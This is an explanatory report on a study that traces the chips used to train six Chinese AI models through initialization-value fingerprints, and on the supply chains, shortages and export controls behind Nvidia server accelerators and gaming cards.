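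Training changes almost all of the starting values but leaves a few unchanged. A model's vocabulary usually has entries for symbols that never appear in the training text, and training may not change the numbers for those entries. Other values change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to the originals. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced these traces of the starting values, then tested the best candidates on values left out of the search.

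A search that large will turn up some matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six Chinese models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so coincidence is a very poor explanation.

The tests on real chips are easier to judge. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran ordinary PyTorch with that seed on an H100 and a B300. The H100 reproduced the values preserved in V3, and the B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and the values no longer matched when DePue changed the seed by one. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows DePue tested.

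The V3 result can also be used to check DeepSeek's own account, since the H800, H100 and H200 share one fingerprint. Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that DePue ran the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and its results matched the developers' statements every time.

Six recent models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

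| Model | Developer | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

These six models came from fewer than six separate training runs, because Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further. One other model, Kimi K2.7-Code, shows signs of both generations. Most of its numbers are Hopper-era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

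### How far the fingerprints can be trusted

A fingerprint identifies the chip that generated a model's starting values, which may not be the chip that trained the model. A developer could create the values on one machine and move them to another. That would be odd for a whole cluster, and the agreement on 24 known models suggests it is rare.

A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same pattern. DePue reproduced the Blackwell layouts on an AMD MI300X with only 148 or 152 of its usual 304 units active. Small differences in arithmetic rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nvidia and AMD chips produce different results for 377 of its preserved values, of which 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. DePue has no such test for the other five models but considers the AMD explanation very unlikely, because a developer would have to configure every chip that generated starting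 values in the same unusual way. The MI300X is also a server accelerator, so under either explanation the starting values came from server accelerators, not gaming cards.

Public accounts of the study don't list gaming cards among the layouts that DePue searched, but the matches are still evidence against gaming cards. An RTX 5090 has 170 active streaming multiprocessors and an RTX 4090 has 128, so neither would normally scatter the starting values in the same pattern as a chip with 132, 148 or 152. A developer could conceivably have generated the starting values on a server accelerator and then trained on gaming cards, but no evidence suggests this.

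The study's figures for cluster size are much less well supported than its identification of chips. iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) gives estimates of 4,500 Blackwell GPUs for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. Its estimate for V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 GPUs for six to eight weeks, with a plausible range of 250 to 4,500. DePue calculated these numbers from each model's size and amount of training text, not from the fingerprints, assuming that one type of chip did all the training and, for V4-Flash, that it ran at 35 percent of its rated speed. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports the study's warning that its authors are not confident in the counts.

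If the estimate for Kimi K3 is about right, it would take around 54,000 RTX 5090s to match its cluster's peak arithmetic. At the study's price of roughly $70,000 per Blackwell GPU, the cluster would have cost about $315 million. A company willing to spend that much and risk legal and political trouble for the chips evidently didn't see gaming cards as a good substitute.

Outside checks of the study are limited. DePue says that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed the results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that the public code initially included data for only five sets of weights, omitting DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. The main test is simple enough for anyone with a B300 and the published files to try.

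US officials had made similar claims earlier, without publishing technical evidence. A senior official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the signs of their use, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In July the US government said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The fingerprints support both claims about the type of chip. DePue found no fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model. DeepSeek may have removed it, but generating the starting values in a different way would also explain its absence.

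The fingerprints can't show where the chips were or who owned them, so they don't prove that anyone broke the law. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data center outside China. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions on use and on sanctioned buyers. It also estimates that a large number of chips have entered China illegally. The fingerprint would be the same whether the chips were rented legally abroad or brought into China illegally.

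### Models trained on Chinese chips

Some Chinese developers have trained large models without Nvidia chips. In 2025, Huawei reported training a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend accelerators. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a large group of accelerators connected by fast links. According to Soha, Meituan developed these clusters itself.

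These models are evidence about how much China depends on Nvidia. They have little bearing on the choice between server accelerators and gaming cards, because the Chinese chips are also server accelerators. If anything, they count slightly against gaming cards, since the superpod is a Chinese version of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack and Meituan chose it for the same kind of work. Links between accelerators are one area where Chinese makers have had to catch up. Epoch AI describes a custom Chinese network with less than half of NVLink's bandwidth and weaker support in common AI software.

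Such cases are still uncommon. Hugging Face found that Chinese developers are increasingly adding domestic chips, but its auditors could document only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, training on Ascend. DePue's analysis matched the latest models from Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun to Hopper, so even Zhipu seems to use both Ascend and Hopper chips. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives.

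### Do these cases make hardware controls futile?

Critics of export controls cite Hunyuan-Large and similar models to argue that controls on hardware are futile if Chinese developers can build strong models with the chips still allowed. Each time a new rule bans a chip, Nvidia designs another that falls just under the limit, and Chinese developers rewrite their software to suit it.

DeepSeek-V3 is the critics' best case, but it is mainly evidence against the 2022 limit on link speed. That limit left the H800 with all of the H100's arithmetic speed for AI, and DeepSeek's engineers found ways to use most of it. The H20 has less arithmetic speed, which software cannot restore. Tencent could still train a large model with H20s, but by the estimate above it needed between four and five times as many chips as it would have with H800s. The control failed if its purpose was to keep China from training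 any strong model, but it partly worked if the purpose was to make training each model slower and more expensive.

*The H20 Problem*, from IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tighter export controls, argues that Chinese companies would probably have developed powerful models much sooner with full access to the chips Nvidia sells in the United States. It cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem had never been money but the bans on chips. Executives have reasons to blame outside obstacles, but he was also admitting a weakness to competitors and investors.

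DeepSeek and Moonshot's apparent use of Blackwell chips suggests that the weaker H800s and H20s were a real handicap, since the companies would otherwise have had little reason to seek out chips that were expensive and politically risky. It also suggests that export controls failed to keep the better chips out of their hands. Fernholz notes that the bans were meant to prevent Chinese laboratories from training on the most powerful chips. If the Blackwells were in data centers abroad, the gap in the rules concerns who may use a chip rather than which chips are covered. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Fernholz's publication, TechCrunch, that it makes no sense to deny Chinese companies chips at home and let them use the same chips in Malaysia.

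Advance notice also weakens controls. According to IFP, news of a planned US restriction on HBM leaked nearly six months before the restriction took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

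## How server accelerators are made and what limits their number

Blackwell chips and their successors are scarce even for buyers who face no export controls. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, described "demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factories, so its supply depends on what a few other companies can make.

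Rubin, which entered volume production in 2026, needs all of them. Each Rubin package holds two large processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and eight stacks of HBM, the same layout as Blackwell.

### Processor dies

The dies come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. Its machines project the circuit pattern onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters across, one rectangle at a time. Each rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 millimeters. Nvidia wanted more circuitry than fits in that area, so each Rubin joins two dies of nearly the maximum size. A wafer has room for about 60 dies, enough for about 30 Rubins if none had defects.

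TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometer process and Rubin chips on its 3-nanometer process. These numbers are labels for manufacturing generations and no longer match any dimension on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for such advanced processes. Samsung and Intel have most of the rest.

AI companies used to be able to get more wafers easily by outbidding makers of phones, personal computers and network chips. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer production, and those other makers used the rest. The share left to outbid them for is shrinking, because Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X are moving to the 3-nanometer process at about the same time as Rubin. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything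 else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. Phone makers still use enough 3-nanometer wafers that a quarter of them would make about 700,000 more Rubins.

New factories take longer. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that it needs two to three years to build one, according to VectorShift, and it expected no relief before 2027 or 2028. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, gives the schedule from TSMC's October call:

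| New 3-nanometer factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Until then, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work and getting more wafers out of its existing factories. It budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for investment in 2026, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). On that July call, the chief financial officer said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion, but by October he was describing equipment supply as tight.

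TSMC has reason to be careful, because a factory that opens after demand has fallen would lose a lot of money. It has sent staff to check how far along construction is at American data centers and whether they have power.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. What makes it different is the assembly:

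1. The maker produces DRAM wafers, leaving room on each die for vertical connections.
2. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. These are called through-silicon vias.
3. It grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, which exposes the far ends of the vias.
4. It stacks the dies, usually 8 or 12 of them, on a base die that handles communication with the processor, and joins the layers electrically.
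5. It fills the gaps with resin, which holds the stack together and helps carry heat away, and tests the result.

Twelve layers of 3 GB each make a 36 GB stack, and eight such stacks give Rubin its 288 GB.

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder, and the ratio could approach four with HBM4. The vias and the circuits for a very wide interface take up space that would otherwise hold memory, and HBM4 doubles the width of that interface. One bad layer or joint can also ruin a whole stack, wasting the good layers in it. With a 99 percent success rate per layer, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work, but at 97 percent per layer, only 69 percent do. Wafers used for HBM also can't be used for other memory, including the graphics memory in gaming cards.

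Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK hynix has almost half the market, according to Nomura figures cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken it recently. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, cite the research firm Bernstein's estimate that Samsung earned more from HBM in the third quarter of 2026. They also report that SK hynix's newest plant, M15X, will reach full capacity by the end of the year. The company's next large site, at Yongin, is still under construction.

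In October SK hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, because new plants take a long time to build and the newest processes are difficult.

These statements come from a company with an 80 percent operating margin and a strong incentive to sound confident. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) shows that "sold out" includes orders still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. Buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need. Still, signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the customers have put down deposits.

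Customers' choices are better evidence about HBM supply than SK hynix's statements. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that some customers are switching from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks, and press accounts name Nvidia as one of them. The same 1,200 memory dies make 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of 8, so a chip designer can build 50% more accelerators with a third less memory in each. A shorter stack keeps its full-width interface, so it need not lose bandwidth. SK hynix adds that its next generation, HBM4E, has more memory per die, which makes up for much of the lost capacity.

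### Advanced packaging

A Rubin needs more than 16,000 data connections between its processor and its eight HBM4 stacks, too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC makes these connections with a method called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It sets the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring almost as fine as a chip's. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections out to the rest of the server. In the version used for Blackwell, small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring, and a cheaper material makes up the rest of the interposer.

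Before the AI boom, few products needed CoWoS, so TSMC had little capacity for it when every leading accelerator came to need it at once. Interposers are also so large that few fit on a wafer. TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with room for up to 12 HBM stacks, and says more than 98 percent of them work, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). By area alone, fewer than 15 interposers of that size fit on a wafer. For 2028, TSMC plans packages 14 times the single-exposure area, and fewer than six of those would fit. As packages grow, the number of finished chips therefore grows more slowly than wafer capacity, though each chip does more.

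TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures in the table are outside estimates. Epoch AI took those through 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which follow the chip industry. The later figures come from three articles. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites TrendForce, and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays the Taiwanese press. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, describes the number as market chatter.

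| Date | Estimated CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | More than 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | TecnoAndroid |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2027 | 227,000 (target) | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | TecnoAndroid |

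Capacity grew about fivefold in two years, according to estimates through 2025, and has kept growing since. Forecasts of when it will double again differ by about a year.

Packaging lines are quicker and cheaper to add than chip factories. The main delay is equipment, which takes seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Even so, its chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026), and Chen found it short in September. TSMC is considering raising the price of CoWoS by as much as 20 percent, though it has not confirmed this.

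Almost all of this work happens in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona factory can already make advanced chips, but the wafers have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, and GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States from 2028. Intel has a competing method, EMIB-T, which puts small silicon bridges directly into the substrate. TecnoAndroid reports estimates that Intel's capacity will equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would help, especially with the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, but it would still be less than a fifth of TSMC's capacity.

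### From package to rack

The substrate under the interposer needs an insulating film called ABF, and one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of it. Several companies in Japan and Taiwan build the substrates. On TSMC's October call, an analyst listed ABF, HBM and packaging as possible constraints on AI chips.

The finished package then has to be tested. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Testing the same number of chips therefore requires several times as much test equipment.

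Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, mount the packages on boards and assemble the racks, including the CPUs, power supplies and NVLink switches. Nvidia designs the switch chips and TSMC makes them, so a buyer who wants NVLink has no other supplier. Buyers have more choice for the network between racks. Nvidia and other companies sell switches and adapters for it, including Broadcom, whose chips are in many of the switches that compete with Nvidia's. Links longer than a few meters usually run over optical fiber, and the lasers for them are in short supply, according to the same analyst.

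Cooling is a large part of the work. The GPUs alone in a GB300 rack can draw 100 kilowatts, about as much as 65 electric room heaters. Liquid pumped through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to the building's cooling system. Many companies can make the cooling parts, and they can add production much faster than TSMC can add a factory. However, a leak or a bad connector can delay a whole rack.

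Rack assembly doesn't seem to be the main limit now. The largest cloud companies put their first Rubin racks into use in about a month, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But the evidence is thinner here than for the chips, because Epoch AI's component data leave out everything at the rack level.

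### How many accelerators reach buyers

Nvidia reports revenue rather than the number of chips it makes. Its data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from the Rubin platform, which was in its first quarter of production shipments.

Unit counts are estimates. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives these for Nvidia:

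| Chip | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5 million | 160,000 |
| H20 | 1 million | 460,000 |
| Blackwell | Not counted separately | 3.1 million |

The figure of 160,000 is the least reliable, because it depends on assuming that a fifth of Nvidia's 2025 output was still Hopper. The Blackwell figure covers chips installed by the end of 2025, so it may include a few made in 2024.

The number of accelerators rose only from 3.5 million to about 3.7 million, but their combined BF16 arithmetic rate nearly tripled, because each Blackwell has two dies and each die is somewhat faster than a Hopper. Nvidia's suppliers made almost twice as many dies, and the Blackwells alone used about 25 million stacks of HBM. Counts of accelerators therefore don't show how fast the supply chain is growing.

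Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounting for about two-thirds of the increase. It also estimates that HBM's share of component costs grew from 52 to 63 percent, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. Processor dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13 to 14 percent, so in 2025 they cost less than a quarter as much as HBM.

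### Which step has limited output

In 2023 the limit was packaging. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage of AI chips on a lack of CoWoS packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes dies, packaging and HBM as all in short supply since that year, but its quarterly estimates begin only in 2024.

Packaging was still the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. During 2025 TSMC's new lines eased the shortage, and HBM became the tighter limit. American designers moved to chips with about twice the memory, which raised demand for HBM by more than new US rules reduced it by cutting off Chinese buyers. By the second half of the year the four designers were using almost all of the world's HBM.

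The change was probably less clear-cut than this. One Epoch AI analysis puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at 80 to 85 percent after the shortage eased, but another puts it at over 90 percent for the whole of 2025. TSMC still described CoWoS as tight in October 2025, according to Futu. Epoch AI's method is also limited because almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS, so a high share would be normal even without a shortage. The estimates are more convincing alongside sold-out order books and reports that some SK hynix customers have offered to pay for new production lines.

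In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive said customers had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. This is plausible because Rubin and its competitors were all moving to the same process. By late 2026, 3-nanometer wafers, CoWoS and HBM were all in short supply.

HBM is probably in the shortest supply of the three. A company would have little reason to use shorter memory stacks unless it could get dies and packaging for more accelerators than it could equip with full-height stacks. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also suggest a memory shortage. They rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October. Memory made up $160 billion of the summer total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, and Nvidia attributed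 most of the latest increase to memory as well. More HBM would allow only a limited increase in accelerator production, though, because the 3-nanometer lines are also full and take longer to expand than packaging.

### Older chips use the same inputs

When parts are short, a company that makes more of one chip has to make fewer of another. IFP applies this to whether Nvidia should sell Hopper chips to China. Hopper and Blackwell share a manufacturing process and CoWoS packaging, and the H200, a Hopper chip, uses the same type of HBM as Blackwell, HBM3E. An H200 built for a Chinese customer can therefore use up parts that would otherwise go into a Blackwell for an American customer.

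An H200 has one die and 141 GB of HBM, while a Blackwell Ultra has two dies of similar size and 288 GB. Two H200s therefore use almost the same dies and memory as one Blackwell Ultra, but together they deliver 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8, compared with 5,000 for the Blackwell Ultra. Making H200s instead yields about a fifth less computing power from the same parts, whoever receives the chips.

This is true only if supply is fixed, as IFP states. If suppliers had spare capacity, or could add it quickly for a buyer willing to pay, Hoppers made for China would add to the total number of chips instead of displacing others. Supply was fixed for most of 2026 because HBM was sold out and TSMC's factories were full. The H100 competes less directly because it uses five stacks of an older type of HBM.

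Hoppers no longer take the exact parts that Rubins need, because Rubin uses a newer process and HBM4. But the two chips still compete for manufacturing capacity. SK hynix makes the HBM for both from the same limited DRAM capacity, and TSMC is converting equipment from its older process to 3-nanometer work, but can't convert machines while they are busy making Hoppers.

Shipments to China have been small so far. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). That is about 2 percent of its data center revenue, and Nvidia assumes no such sales in its forecast for the next quarter.

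### China's parallel supply chain

China has its own companies working on each step. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, SMIC makes most of the processor dies, and CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, is trying to produce HBM. Foreign governments restrict what each of them can buy.

SMIC's main problem is equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. SMIC uses an older type of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. In mid-2025, Epoch AI wrote that SMIC's reported yield, the share of dies that work, was below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same generation of process. At those yields, SMIC needs at least 1.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of working dies. Some in the industry believe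 its yield is lower than reported.

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 of the 910B and 910C together in 2025. The 910C joins two 910B dies and does 16-bit arithmetic at about three-quarters of the H200's rate. IFP estimates that China's output of AI computing power was 1 to 4 percent of American output in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

IFP favors tight controls, but a simple check gives a similar answer for 2025. If Huawei met its target, the combined 16-bit rate of its chips was 2 to 4 percent of that of Nvidia's 3.1 million Blackwells, depending on the mix of the two models. Including accelerators from other Chinese companies would raise the percentage, and including those from Google, Amazon and AMD would lower it.

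Chinese production can grow even as its share falls. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, but IFP expected American output to grow faster still. IFP's estimates assume that the United States and its allies keep and tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment.

Output in 2025 may also overstate how much SMIC can produce, because Huawei had a large stock of foreign dies. Epoch AI cites an estimate that TSMC unknowingly made more than 2 million Ascend dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. That is enough for a million 910Cs, more than Huawei planned to build in 2025.

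Huawei has relied on foreign memory in the same way. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US controls ended such sales. If each stack held 16 GB, a 910C would need eight to reach its 128 GB, and the shipment would be enough for about 875,000 chips. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design, but a Chinese factory still has to make it. CXMT started years behind SK hynix and has to learn to stack memory chips as well as make them. Better yields at SMIC would add few accelerators without enough HBM for the extra dies.

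## How gaming cards are made and why they run short

The RTX 5090 was also scarce in late 2026, although it needs no 3-nanometer wafers, CoWoS packaging or HBM. In October it sold for $4,000 to $5,000 or more, compared with $1,999 at launch, according to VGC's *Nvidia has reportedly stopped producing RTX 5090 cards* (2026). Gaming cards depend on the same chip factories and memory makers as server accelerators, and AI customers pay those suppliers more.

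### From die to buyer

An RTX 5090 has one processor die, the GB202, which TSMC makes on the same 4-nanometer generation as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell server chips. The die measures about 750 square millimeters, according to Nvidia's white paper, so about 70 fit on a wafer. Because Nvidia leaves 22 of the die's processing blocks switched off, it can still sell many dies that have a few faulty blocks.

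A packaging company then mounts the die on a small substrate, without an interposer. The card's 16 GDDR7 memory chips, 2 GB each, sit outside the package and have few enough connections that an ordinary circuit board can link them to the GPU. The substrate uses ABF film, as do the much larger substrates under server chips.

Nvidia sells some finished cards under its own name but leaves most of the assembly to board makers such as Asus and MSI. It supplies them with kits, according to an unnamed board maker in TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored to halt RTX 5060 production*. A kit typically contains the GPU and its memory. The board maker solders these parts to a circuit board, adds power circuits and a cooler, and tests the card. Distributors sell the cards to shops and PC makers, and many owners later resell them.

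Server accelerators are made and sold differently from gaming cards, starting at the packaging stage. According to the *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report, the company sells its data center products as racks, parts of racks or modules, largely through server manufacturers.

### The two chains compared

The market tracker Jon Peddie Research reports in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 12.5 million graphics boards for desktop computers in the second quarter of 2026. Quarterly shipments have stayed close to 12 million since mid-2025, or about 48 million a year. Nvidia's share was 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot. At that share, Nvidia would supply about 44 million boards a year.

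Most of these boards are much cheaper than an RTX 5090. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, valued one quarter's 12.0 million boards at $8.8 billion, or about $730 each on average. Neither Nvidia nor Peddie has published a count of RTX 5090s.

| | Gaming cards | Server accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | One die; about 70 GB202s fit on a wafer | Two larger dies in a Blackwell or Rubin; enough for about 30 chips fit on a wafer |
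| Memory | GDDR7, 32 GB on an RTX 5090 | HBM, 288 GB on a Blackwell Ultra or Rubin |
| Packaging | Ordinary substrate, no interposer | CoWoS, nearly all of it in Taiwan |
| Assembly | Many board makers | Contract manufacturers that build servers and racks |
| Buyers | Millions of individuals, PC makers and small businesses | Mostly cloud companies and AI developers |
| Units per year | About 48 million boards of all brands | About 3.7 million from Nvidia in 2025 |
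| Price | RTX 5090: $1,999 at launch, $4,000 to $5,000 or more in October 2026 | H100: $25,000 to $30,000; Blackwell: roughly $70,000 |
| Traceability | Poor after the first sale | Better, because buyers are fewer and installations larger |

Server prices are approximate because Nvidia sells accelerators together with other equipment. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* estimates that a planned site in Ohio could take 1.5 million GPUs per generation and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including networking and CPUs.

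Nvidia ships about 12 gaming cards for every server accelerator but earns far more from the accelerators. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its data center revenue was $107.6 billion and its Edge Computing revenue was $8.2 billion. Edge Computing covers GeForce gaming products, workstations and other local AI hardware, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), so gaming revenue was at most a thirteenth of data center revenue.

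A more exact figure is no longer available because Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately at the start of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in early 2026, according to Wccftech. In fiscal 2026, gaming brought in $16 billion, according to gram.pl's *Nvidia porzuca graczy*, or 7 percent of the $215.9 billion total that Nvidia reported. The $16 billion included laptops and game console chips. Nvidia also reports revenue for a Graphics segment, which was $9.8 billion in the latest quarter, but that segment combines gaming and workstation products.

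Gaming cards are also harder to trace than server accelerators. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's data center revenue, or 56 percent. One of them, Amazon's AWS, plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive. An investigator tracing server chips could start with a short list of companies and with buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. A gaming card fits in a backpack, and a reseller can collect hundreds from different shops and private sellers. Board makers put serial numbers on their cards, but these don't show who owns a card after a cash sale.

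Nvidia can still lose track of server accelerators because it sells many through server makers and distributors and doesn't always deal with the final user.

### How AI demand squeezed graphics memory

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make GDDR7 as well as HBM, so every DRAM wafer they assign to HBM or ordinary server memory leaves less for gaming cards.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard DRAM, so the 288 GB in a Blackwell Ultra uses about as much area as 864 GB of standard DRAM. The same area could hold the memory for somewhat fewer than 27 RTX 5090s, at 32 GB each, because GDDR7 also takes more area per bit than standard DRAM.

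Gaming is also a smaller market than AI for memory makers. The Blackwells that Nvidia sold in 2025 used about 25 million HBM stacks. If each stack held 24 GB, making them took as much wafer area as about 1.8 billion GB of standard DRAM. If the average graphics board has 12 GB, which is only a guess, a year's supply of 48 million boards needs less than 600 million GB. Memory makers could therefore give up much of their graphics business for a modest increase in their AI business.

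When the RTX 50 series went on sale in early 2025, GDDR7 was scarce because it was new. Sims (2025), in *RAM shortages could derail Nvidia's RTX 50 Super series launch plans*, wrote that this probably contributed to the cards' low stocks and high prices. By November many of the cards had fallen to about their list prices, and the RTX 5070 briefly sold for $100 below list. But AI data centers were already using up memory makers' inventories, and companies buying DRAM were reportedly paying inflated prices for partial shipments. Micron left the consumer memory business at about the same time.

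In February 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that she expected supply constraints to limit gaming sales, as PC Gamer reported in *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming*. She described demand as strong and, according to gram.pl, said that Nvidia would love to have more supply but expected several very tight quarters. Her statement is the best evidence that supply was holding gaming sales back, because executives rarely volunteer that they can't meet demand unless investors need to know.

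News about GDDR7 itself is less certain. *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) reported in July that 3 GB chips cost two to three times as much as 2 GB chips, or 1.3 to 2 times as much per gigabyte. Nvidia reportedly needed the 3 GB chips for new gaming cards with more memory, but held back the cards because of the price.

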